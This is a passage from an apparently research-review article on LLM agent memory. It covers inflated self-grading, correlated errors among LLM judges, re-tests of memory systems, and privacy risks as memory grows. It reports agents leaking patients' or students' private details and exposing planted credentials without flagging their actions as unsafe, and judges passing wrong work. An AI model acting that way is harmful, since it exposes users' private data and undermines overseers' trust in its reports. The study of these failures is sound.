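When the agent depends more strongly on memory, with κ = 0.75 and the other values unchanged, the equations have two resting points, at 40% and 80% wrong memories. A bank that starts below 80% settles at 40%, while one that starts above 80% becomes entirely wrong. At κ ≈ 0.79 the two resting points meet and vanish, and above that value any bank ends up entirely wrong. The lower point stays stable until then in Asadolahi and colleagues' equations, although they describe it as losing its stability at a critical κ. A bank can become entirely wrong only if e₀ + κ is at least 1, meaning that an agent whose trusted memories were all wrong would fail every task.

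Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that real models can show this kind of split. In their experiments, a model answers a question after reading a random sample of stored records, then adds its answer to a store that never deletes anything. When 90% of the records were false at the start, most runs ended near either the lowest or the highest false share that the store could reach, and very few ended near the average over all runs. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended between about 31% and 51% false, where an even spread would have put 20.6%.

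The split arises because a model is more likely to copy a falsehood when more of the records it reads agree on it. Prior knowledge offers some protection. On 36 real facts, when every record a model read was false, it copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41% for those it knew best. An obvious safeguard, storing only answers that the model gave consistently, raised the false share to 99.3% for every model because the false majority was consistent. These results depend on random retrieval; ranking records by similarity instead changed the share of runs that ended in the false state by 50 points.

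Banks with the same average error rate can therefore differ greatly in how their errors are spread across topics. A bank with 40% wrong memories might have a moderate number of errors on every topic, or be nearly all correct on some topics and nearly all wrong on others.

A wrong lesson can keep its influence after it is deleted, because the attempts that followed it stay in the memory bank and a model can derive the same wrong rule from them again (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026, *More Memory, Worse Agents*). Regularly replacing entries limits the damage. According to *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), if each update turns a right entry wrong with a probability of at most γ and corrects a wrong one with a probability of at least λ, the share of wrong entries eventually stays at or below γ/(γ + λ).

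### Why a second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes

A natural remedy is to have another model check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues tried several checkers on the bank of 300 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each checker could lower a grade but not raise one. Before any correction, the grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth, where 1 would be perfect.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade's errors | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Change in the bank's correlation with the truth |
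|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answers sampled again | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Same model, as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

The panel of three GPT-5.4 models did worse than its strongest member. The errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69, so averaging their verdicts could not remove the mistakes they shared. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best possible weighting, which Asadolahi and colleagues found using the true answers, did far worse than the check against retrieved evidence.

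That check used information looked up for each question instead of a model's recall. It lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 passed memories, all of them wrong. This left 21 trusted memories, 15 correct and 6 wrong. Lowering 123 grades at random would have removed about 13 of the 15 correct memories from the trusted set.

Applying one rule to all the grades would not have worked either. If a right answer and a wrong answer have the same grade, any formula that uses only the grade will leave them equal. Separating them requires other evidence about each answer.

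The evidence check was by far the most accurate checker and one of the most independent. No accurate checker in the table shared the self-grade's mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the evidence check's success came from independence. The first row shows that independence alone is not enough. Sampling the same model's answers again produced errors unrelated to the self-grade's, but the resulting verdicts were a poor guide to the truth.

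### Is independence necessary?

Asadolahi and colleagues call error independence a necessary condition for correcting inflated grades. Their proof starts from the error in the stored grade, b, and the error in the second judge's verdict, ν, each measured as the difference from the truth. The correction moves the grade a fraction α of the way towards the verdict, so the new error is

b′ = (1 − α)b + αν

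The judge's error has two parts, ν = βb + η. The first repeats the original error to a degree β, and the second, η, is uncorrelated with it. The variance of the corrected error is then

Var(b′) = [1 − α(1 − β)]²·Var(b) + α²·Var(η)

A small enough step reduces the variance whenever β is below 1, but no correction can reduce it when β is 1 or more, because the bracket is then never below 1. The proof therefore rules out only judges that repeat the original errors at full strength or more. A judge whose errors partly overlap with the original ones can still help, though the benefit shrinks quickly as β rises. When η has the same variance as the original error, the best step removes half the variance if β is 0, a third if β is 0.3 and only 4% if β is 0.8.

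The table fits this weaker conclusion. GPT-5.4 made many of the same errors as the self-grade but still raised the bank's correlation with the truth from 0.22 to 0.32. The gain was positive in 94% of random resamples of the data, so it could still be due to chance. If the gain is real, a checker can help without being fully independent, although independence makes its corrections more effective.

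Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a larger panel has. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

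The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when they could use the correct answers. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time.

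These were short language problems, many chosen because people disagree about them, so the numbers may not apply to judges of agent attempts. Still, they make it risky to multiply error rates as if judges were independent, as in the earlier calculation where requiring three passes cut the share of wrong results from 44% to 8%.

Second reviewers can be much more useful when they have evidence to examine. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two different models attempt each customer-service task twice. A third model wrote lessons from the four attempts. The first two models then separately reviewed each lesson against the attempts, the company's rules and the tool responses, and the system stored a lesson only if both approved it.

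| Rule for storing lessons | Correct, among stored lessons | Correct lessons stored | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| First reviewer approves | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Second reviewer approves | 91.7% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| Both approve | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |

The first reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the second approved 32%. If their mistakes were independent, about 13% of the wrong lessons would get approval from both, and 12% did, so the reviewers showed no sign of tending to approve the same wrong lessons. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons they tested, but the percentages would fit a set of only 125 lessons, 25 of them wrong, with both reviewers approving three of those 25. Some correlation could easily be missed in a sample that small.

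The contrast with the factual questions makes sense, because a model that has to recall an obscure fact may have learned the same error as the model it is checking, while a reviewer with a written policy can compare the lesson with the policy. Zhu and colleagues describe a task that forbids paying with travel certificates. The agent tries anyway, and the system rejects the payment. A bad reflection would attribute the rejection to the order of the steps and recommend trying the same payment again. Either reviewer could reject that lesson by reading the rule.

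### The BIRD experiment

To test whether inflated grades harm an agent's work, Asadolahi and colleagues ran a memory agent on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past questions, along with the queries it had written for them and their grades. One model planned the new query, wrote it and graded the result. Retrieval depended on similarity alone, so an inflated grade could do harm only by making the agent trust a past query more.

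They compared this agent with one without memory and one with corrected grades. The two runs used different question orders, which could not affect the agent without memory.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory with corrected grades | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The correction, called LUCID, made no extra calls to a model and never used the reference answer. It changed a pass to a fail if the query showed any of three warning signs:

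- it produced an error, ran out of time or gave different results when run twice;
- it returned nothing, or only blank values, for a question that expected an answer;
- it filtered on a specific name or similar text that did not appear in the question, perhaps because the agent had copied it from an old memory.

Flagged memories stayed in the bank, where the agent could treat them as warnings. About 90% of them were wrong, compared with 46% of all memories. Many wrong memories showed none of the signs and went unflagged, but this left the bank no worse than before. The threshold h/(g + h) from the section on lessons applies to flags too, so if demoting a good memory does as much harm as demoting a wrong one does good, more than half of the flags have to be right for flagging to help.

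Correcting the grades raised accuracy by 1.9 points in the first run (95% interval: 0.2 to 3.6) and by 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). Because the two agents differed only in their stored grades, this is good evidence that inflated grades had been lowering the agent's accuracy. An agent could instead use the same warning signs to rewrite a query immediately, which might help more than correcting its memory, but the experiment did not test this.

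The agent still scored slightly higher with self-graded memory than with no memory, by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions. Asadolahi and colleagues give no interval for this difference. It could be due to chance if its uncertainty is similar to that of the correction's effect, which is about 1.7 points either way in a single run. There is no sign in the results that the memory did net harm, even though the grader passed about three-quarters of the agent's wrong queries.

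### Did the BIRD errors really compound?

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested their feedback model on the BIRD data. The agent's error rate was 32% when it had read no wrong memories marked as correct, and 61% when all four memories it had read were wrong but marked as correct. A linear fit gave κ = 0.38. Using these values, along with a leniency of 0.76 and a sensitivity of 0.90, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong. The actual share was 42%. They calculate that it would have been only 28% without feedback, and conclude that the errors had compounded.

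That conclusion depends on using 32% as the error rate without feedback. The agent with no memory failed 47.6% of the questions. If the same grader had judged that agent's work, the wrong share of passed attempts would have been

0.476 × 0.76 / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) ≈ 43%

This is closer to the observed 42% than the feedback model's prediction, even though it assumes no feedback. The bank's composition is therefore no evidence that errors compounded, since a lenient grader would produce that composition from an agent that fails almost half the time.

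The 32% is probably low partly because a question whose nearest neighbours all have correct answers is likely to concern a database that the agent handles well. Asadolahi and colleagues found that errors also rose with wrong memories within each difficulty level (simple, moderate and challenging), so differences between the levels can't be the whole explanation. But a database with confusing column names could cause errors at every level.

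The researchers also recalculated κ as if the agent had retrieved one, two or eight memories, without running the agent again. With eight, κ rose from 0.38 to 0.44, although the agent had read only four of them. The other four can't have misled it, so again some of the association may come from similar questions being hard in similar ways. The increase is small enough that chance could also explain it.

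If κ measured a purely causal effect, it would help explain why self-graded memory did no net harm. The agent's error rate would reach 47.6%, its level without memory, only if about 41% of the memories it read were wrong but marked correct. On average, 34% were.

### Other tests with wrong labels

Ouyang and colleagues flipped some of the judge's verdicts and concluded that ReasoningBank is robust to its judge's mistakes. The BIRD grader's error rates imply that only about 60% of its verdicts were correct, which is below the 70% to 90% range in which ReasoningBank's results hardly changed. The grader's errors were also mostly false passes, whereas Ouyang and colleagues flipped passes and fails at the same rate.

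The two systems also use verdicts differently. In ReasoningBank, the verdict affects only how the model writes the lesson, which the agent later reads without a grade. A false pass therefore doesn't cause a lesson to be retrieved more often or marked as approved, and can do harm only by making the lesson itself worse. Some advice, such as checking every page of a customer's orders, could be the same whether the model is explaining a success or a failure.

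ReasoningBank helped less when the agent read lessons from more past tasks. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one past task, 46.0% with lessons from two and 44.4% with lessons from four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that additional lessons bring conflicts or noise.

Wrong labels did more damage in an experiment where the agents copied whole past solutions. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared four policies for adding to memory, using GPT-4o-mini in most of their experiments. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on networked devices. All four policies started from the same small set of examples.

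| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model passes | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt made two of the agents perform worse than adding nothing to memory. Using a language-model judge to choose which attempts to store nearly doubled the success rate on health records, but on driving it did worse than adding nothing. True labels gave the best result on all three tasks. On driving, the agent stored almost as many attempts with the judge as with true labels (1,161 memories in the final bank compared with 1,178), so the 14-point gap between them must come mainly from which attempts were stored.

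Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. As the memory bank grows, the agent finds closer matches and copies their outputs more faithfully, including outputs that are wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of individual wrong lessons. They selected new retail tasks for which the system had retrieved a lesson that human annotators had confirmed was wrong, and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions. With the wrong lesson in place, the agent repeated the mistake in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. When the researchers removed only the lesson from the prompt, the agent repeated the mistake in 30% of runs and succeeded in 55%. When they corrected the lesson instead, it repeated the mistake in 20% and succeeded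 in 65%.

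## Testing whether memory makes the agent better

An agent may succeed more often in its second month than in its first because the lessons in its memory help, because the tasks became easier or because its judge became more lenient. A test must separate these explanations to show that memory helped. Most published tests of self-improving web agents ran the tasks only once and in a fixed order, so luck and task order could also explain their results.

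### What a sound test needs

| Part of the test | Error it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same agent with its memory switched off | Crediting memory with what the model could already do |
| Retries without memory, at the same cost | Crediting memory with the effect of extra attempts |
| Several complete runs, each starting from an empty memory | Mistaking luck for a gain |
| Several random task orders | Mistaking a favourable order for a good method |
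| New tasks, with the memory frozen | Mistaking stored answers for skills that carry over |
| True results, separate from the judge that feeds the memory | Counting false passes as improvement |

The no-memory baseline has to be the same agent, because a new memory system may come with a newer model or better instructions. Snorkel AI's *continual learning bench* defines an agent's gain as its reward minus the reward of the same system with no stored state. The tasks also need something in common, because even a perfect memory will show no gain if nothing carries over between them. *AgentCL* builds sequences in which the agent can reuse earlier solutions or routines in later tasks, and compares them with sequences that don't guarantee such reuse.

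Writing and reading lessons takes computation that the agent could use for retries instead. If memory adds a fifth to the computation for each task, the fair comparison is with a no-memory agent that may retry one task in five. In the SelfSuite experiments described earlier, the retry clearly helped and the memory did not.

Repetition matters more for an agent with memory than for one without, because all the tasks in a run share one memory bank. A lucky lesson near the start can affect hundreds of later results, so a test has to count runs, not tasks, as its independent observations. If the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ_M with memory and σ₀ without, the difference between the averages of n runs of each has a standard error of

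√[(σ_M² + σ₀²) / n]

On WebArena's 180 code-hosting tasks, Ye and colleagues measured a standard deviation in success rate between runs of 2.8 points with ReasoningBank and 1.5 without memory. The difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 3.2 points with one run of each and 1.3 with six runs of each. With one run of each, a memory that had no effect would appear to raise or lower the success rate by more than 3 points about a third of the time.

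The judge that decides what enters the memory should not also score the test. The judged success rate can rise without real improvement if the agent's failures become more convincing. Memory could cause this, because it fills with work the judge accepted, which the agent then copies.

These precautions are affordable for small models. Ye and colleagues spent about $25 on one run through WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-5-mini. At that price, three runs in each of three task orders would cost about $225, and matching runs without memory would cost about another $225.

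### Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, tested again

Ye and colleagues applied several of these checks to Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful web tasks, and ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons from successes and failures. They ran the tests on WebArena, VisualWebArena and SCUBA, which has 267 tasks in customer relationship management software. GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and wrote the memories.

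After every task, the memory writer received the benchmark's result instead of a judge's verdict, so a lenient judge can't explain the findings. Some of the results are still wrong because of flaws in the benchmarks' rules. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
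| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9% | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, default | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

With WebArena's tasks in their default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points (p = 0.23), so a useless memory would produce a gap at least that large 23% of the time. With three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07. A small real gain is plausible, but the experiment does not establish one.

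The average also combines gains on some sites with losses on others. ReasoningBank raised the success rate on shopping tasks from 45.8% to 52.8%, but lowered it from 53.2% to 48.6% on map tasks and from 34.0% to 27.8% on tasks that involve several sites. With six runs, some gains and some losses on individual sites were statistically significant.

Ye and colleagues suggest that these memory systems help less when the agent is already strong. GPT-5-mini without memory completed 55.3% of the 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used, slightly more than the 53.9% they reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro with ReasoningBank. But a stronger model is only part of the explanation, because Ye and colleagues also found a smaller gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On all 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised its score from 49.0% to 51.0%, a gain of 2.0 points compared with the 7.2 originally reported. The two studies used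 different task sets and agent software, and the original figure came from a single run.

### How memory can magnify luck

Web agents are inconsistent even without memory. Over three runs, the no-memory agent solved 65.4% of the WebArena tasks at least once but only 43.3% every time, so its result changed between runs on more than a fifth of the tasks. When an agent has memory, these chance results can also change the lessons it reads in later tasks.

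Ye and colleagues tested two memory systems on 12 groups of tasks, measuring how much results varied from run to run with and without memory. Results varied more with memory in 17 of the 24 cases, and in 11 of those the variation grew by more than half. On WebArena's map tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 with ReasoningBank.

However, a standard deviation from three runs is only a rough estimate. The 24 cases are also not independent, because both memory systems were compared with the same baseline runs. The pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 cases with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about as often as chance would produce. Single runs were still unreliable for every model. For example, with GPT-OSS-120B and ReasoningBank, the best and worst runs on the forum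 tasks differed by 13.2 points.

A third memory system did no better. Its reflection agent reads each attempt and the true result, then edits files that can include the agent's own instructions. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks such as managing calendars and email, memory lowered the overall success rate from 24.5% to 22.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. With memory, results varied more between runs in 10 of 16 cases.

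### The hidden easy-to-hard order

Earlier studies gave agents the WebArena tasks in order of ID number. Ye and colleagues plotted the no-memory agent's success rate in that order for three sets of tasks. In two of the sets, the rate started at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. The people who wrote the benchmark may have started with the simpler tasks.

Starting with easy tasks gives a memory system many early successes to learn from, but users of a real agent have no reason to send easy requests first. With the WebArena tasks shuffled, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points below the agent without memory, and Agent Workflow Memory scored more than 5 points below it. On VisualWebArena, shuffling also hurt Agent Workflow Memory, while ReasoningBank did slightly better than in the default order. With the other two models, ReasoningBank also scored below the agent without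 memory on one shuffle of WebArena, by 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The reason for the loss is still unclear. In a shuffled order, more of ReasoningBank's early lessons come from failures on hard tasks, and some of those lessons may be wrong. That cannot explain the loss with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores only successes.

Ye and colleagues also compared every task order with the same no-memory runs. If an agent's changes to a website, such as a new forum post, persist into later tasks, a different order could make some tasks harder even for an agent without memory. Running the no-memory agent in the shuffled orders would show whether this happened.

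### A distance formula that spread

One WebArena task asks whether a driver can reach Duquesne University from Pittsburgh Airport within an hour. The map page failed to show a route, so the agent took the coordinates of both places from the page's address and applied the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere:

d = 2R·arcsin √[sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁·cos φ₂·sin²(Δλ/2)]

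R is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The result was about 21.7 km. The agent multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for bends in the roads, estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes and answered yes. The benchmark checked only for the word "yes", so the attempt passed.

The model then stored a lesson to calculate a route from coordinates whenever the map's own directions fail. The estimate was good enough for a question with such a wide margin but a poor substitute for the route planner when a task asks for an exact travel time, and the lesson didn't include that limit. When the lesson entered the memory depended on chance, and the earlier it did, the more often the agent retrieved and used it on later tasks. This is one way two runs of the same agent can come to behave increasingly differently.

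The memory writer also produced bad lessons because it lacked information about the environment's limits. These included using a website's programming interface, although the agent could only operate a browser, and asking the user for confirmation, although no user was there to reply. An agent that asked could wait until its time ran out. In another case, the agent correctly answered that spending on a certain date was $0.00, but the check accepted only "0". To account for this false fail, the memory writer produced a lesson about looking for purchases made under other accounts.

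Ye and colleagues tried to prevent such lessons by giving the memory writer the details of the benchmark's check, error messages from the browser, and an instruction to avoid programming interfaces, outside websites and requests for confirmation. Together, these additions raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second.

They report that this closed 31% of the loss. Measured against the no-memory agent, the losses were 5.0 and 4.1 points and the gains were 2.9 and 1.1, which would make it 44%. Using ReasoningBank's score in the default order as the baseline instead gives about 33%, which is closer to the reported figure. The improved memory still did worse than no memory in both shuffled orders, and the details of the check included information about the right answer that a deployed agent would rarely have.

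### Replacing lessons with filler

A better score with memory does not prove that the agent used what the memory contained. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use their memory by damaging it and checking whether the success rate changed, across four memory systems, 13 models and nine benchmarks.

Some of the systems showed the agent whole trajectories from past successes. The researchers emptied these trajectories, shuffled their steps or replaced them with trajectories from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed lessons, corrupted key details in them, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols such as "%$#&".

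Damaging the trajectories lowered success on most tasks, whereas damaging the lessons usually made little difference. The same pattern appeared in six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each of these models wrote its own lessons, so the larger ones should have had better lessons to read.

ReasoningBank stores lessons but no trajectories, so Zhao and colleagues could use it to test lessons alone. When they removed the lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on all four WebArena sites they tested. But when they replaced the lessons with corrupted text, irrelevant advice or filler, success fell only slightly or rose. They conclude that the gains may come from having a block of text where the lessons would go, regardless of its meaning.

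Chance could account for part of this pattern. If removing the lessons had no real effect, success would still fall on all four sites one time in sixteen. A moderate loss caused by filler could also easily go undetected, given the variation that Ye and colleagues measured. But the result also shows a weakness in the no-memory baseline. Switching off the memory removes both the lessons and the text around them, so a sound test should also include a placebo, such as irrelevant lessons of the same length.

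Results from SCUBA also favour trajectories over lessons. Ye and colleagues found that the agent completed 33.2% of the tasks using Synapse, which shows it whole past successes, compared with 31.1% using ReasoningBank and 29.7% without memory. On WebArena, however, Ouyang and colleagues had found that ReasoningBank did better than Synapse.

### Why agents neglect lessons

Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that many lessons are too vague to guide an action or don't fit the task. To see how lessons could do harm, they examined WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, distraction from the user's goal accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the site. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the map site, half came from the agent assuming, without checking, that something existed or would work.

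Lessons also seem to have little influence on models' outputs. The researchers estimated the influence of each part of the prompt by combining the model's attention to it with the output's sensitivity to that attention. Lessons had consistently low influence, past trajectories had moderate influence, and the current attempt had the greatest influence in the network's later layers.

On some tasks, the agent may not need memory. On two sets of factual questions, damaging either kind of memory changed the score by at most five questions in 100, presumably because the model could rely on what it had learned in training.

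### Why a single lesson can still change a choice

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the experiment on chance failures disappears when both are expressed as success rates. In that experiment, reading one lesson made models choose the worse of two tools 11.2 percentage points more often. Taking the middle of each range, the better tool succeeded about 87% of the time and the worse one about 60%, so the change in choice would lower success by only about 3 points. A drop that small would be easy to miss in a single run of a web benchmark.

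Lessons can also help on some tasks and hurt on others. Suppose that, across 100 tasks, they turn six failures into successes and four successes into failures. Replacing the lessons with filler would reduce the number of successes by only two, even though the lessons had changed ten results. The failures that Zhao and colleagues examined show that lessons did sometimes change the outcome. Comparing results task by task, with several runs of each, would reveal effects that cancel out in the total.

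The experiments that found strong effects also involved situations where the lesson was directly relevant. In the tool experiment, the lesson concerned the model's next choice, and Zhu and colleagues tested wrong lessons only on tasks where the system had retrieved them. In ordinary use, many retrieved lessons have little bearing on the next decision, just as most of the hints that Yin and colleagues tested hardly changed the model's choice.

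A test in which filler does no harm on average therefore doesn't show that a bad lesson is harmless. The few lessons that closely match the situation may still determine what the agent does.

### Safety as memory grows

Success rates can also miss other harms, such as leaks of private information. For example, an office assistant for a medical practice might store notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, when another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant might retrieve those notes and include the first patient's private details in its reply. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether such violations become more common as an agent's memory fills with ordinary, harmless records.

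Counting violations over time does not show whether memory makes the agent better. The researchers ran email assistants through 1,867 messages from an Enron employee, sent in the period before the company collapsed. The total number of violations grew both with and without memory, while the emails were becoming more sensitive.

They therefore saved copies of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. The agent could read the memory during these tests but not add to it. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if it met three conditions:

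- a language-model judge flagged the reply written with memory as unsafe;
- the judge passed the reply to the same request written without memory;
- the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved record.

The tests used eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two synthetic sets of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the synthetic sets, the share of requests that led to such a violation generally rose as memory grew, reaching 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old records. The share stayed at about 10% to 20% for a design that favoured recent records. On the Enron emails, it was roughly 5% to 15%. The researchers chose many of the requests because those requests had caused violations in a pilot study, so these figures do not estimate how often violations happen in normal use.

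Shuffling the history did not remove the upward trend, although it greatly reduced violations for one design that organises memories in a tree. Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that the content of the memories matters more than the order in which they arrived.

### False alarms in the safety judge

The judge in these experiments was much better at catching violations than at recognising safe replies. A person checked its verdicts on 855 pairs of replies. Among the replies written with memory, the judge raised 112 false alarms and missed two violations. Of the 161 violations it attributed to memory, 81 were real, a precision of 50%. On the registrar's tasks, precision was 29%.

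The judge typically raised false alarms when the agent gave students their own records or followed a normal office procedure. It also sometimes reported a leak of information that was not in the reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore describe their violation rates as upper bounds. They argue that the false alarms cannot have created the upward trend, because none of the causes of these errors depends on how much the agent has stored.

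The audit weakens that argument. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe replies written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it, so retrieved records evidently made the judge more likely to flag safe replies. A larger memory could increase that effect by supplying more records about similar people. Reporting the false-alarm rate for each memory size would show whether it does.

The human labels still support a link between memory and unsafe replies. In the audited sample, the person found 83 unsafe replies without memory and 177 with it.

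A second experiment used no judge. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which an agent runs on the user's computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. They placed unique strings in files of passwords and other credentials, then searched the agent's replies, files and logs for those strings. The agent's memory contained its own note on how to carry out a task, along with up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless notes about unrelated work.

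In all seven combinations of model and platform tested, agents exposed credentials more often as their memory grew. With the fullest memory, GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in 10% of tests on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. There were only 20 test requests, so these rates correspond to two and six exposures. The agents never reported that their actions were unsafe.

The researchers suggest that a long memory dilutes the agent's attention to safety and that routine notes about configuration make accessing credentials seem normal. Because the added notes concerned other work, the length of the text alone could also explain the effect. Repeating the test with equally long notes on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help separate these explanations.

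### Returning puzzles and new ones

Memory can make familiar tasks easier without helping with unfamiliar ones. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured the two effects separately using ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

The agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule appears in eight puzzles, sometimes far apart and always with a new grid, so the agent can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. The agent learns only whether each answer is correct, but it can request worked examples of the rule. It gets one penalty point for each wrong answer and each example, up to eight of each, and the full 16 for an unsolved puzzle.

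After these 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent and test it on 100 new grids for the 25 familiar rules and on 100 puzzles with rules it has never met. They compare its spending with that of the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

share saved = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / cost without memory

An agent that uses 40% of its budget without memory and 30% with it has cut its use by a quarter. The next table gives results for two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, in a harness called prime-agent. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and memory.

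| Learner | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, harness as supplied | 25% | 0% |
| GLM, examples stored automatically | 44% | −2% |
| GLM, harness with expert instructions | 74% | 7% |
| GLM, tested programs stored automatically | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen, harness as supplied | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen, examples stored automatically | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen, tested programs stored automatically | 65% | 3% |
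| Qwen, weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% |

With the harness as supplied, neither model saved as much on familiar rules as a simple program that kept every example it had paid for. Only changing the model's weights produced a clear saving on new rules. The other figures in the last column were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

GLM's problem was partly retrieval. It had stored a description of every rule, but the harness showed it only six memories per puzzle and chose them before the next puzzle was known. GLM saw the right description on only 40 of 154 returns. In the same harness, GPT-6 Luna never marked a memory for use in later sessions, so nothing carried over. A second harness reloaded its stored advice, but the advice was too general to reduce spending.

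Expert instructions fixed most of this for familiar rules. They told the model to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples, store it and reuse it. With these instructions, GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72% in three harnesses. Qwen could not follow this procedure on its own. When GLM wrote the memories and both GLM and Qwen had the instructions, Qwen saved 34% on familiar rules but still showed no measurable gain on new ones.

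In the weight training, Qwen learned from a stronger model, GLM, rather than from pass-or-fail results. Qwen attempted the puzzles, GLM supplied the move it would have made in each situation, and training made Qwen's replies more like GLM's. Lenton and colleagues also tried some methods without a stronger teacher, but these failed. After training on GLM's moves, Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles with new rules, up from 13 to 26. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the harness, since untrained Qwen solved 31 of the same puzzles in a simpler set-up without tools.

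All the agents saw the puzzles in the same order, so the experiment does not show whether a different order would change the results. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load, which may have put it at a disadvantage. ARC puzzles are designed to require almost no outside knowledge, so lessons might transfer better in a workplace where many tasks follow the same policy.

### Anthropic's experiments with notes and offline review

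Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent with any memory system has to choose what to remember before it knows what its next task will be. One response is to review the memory offline between tasks, reorganising it and correcting mistakes. Anthropic calls this "dreaming".

*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an older model that accumulated 413 memory files and a newer one that kept only 10 and got much further. The newer model recorded plans and rules it had tested, not information it could already see. The two models also differed in general ability, so the comparison doesn't show that keeping fewer files caused the better result. Lorica also describes an experiment in which an incorrect note about a location repeatedly sent an agent the wrong way until an offline review corrected the note.

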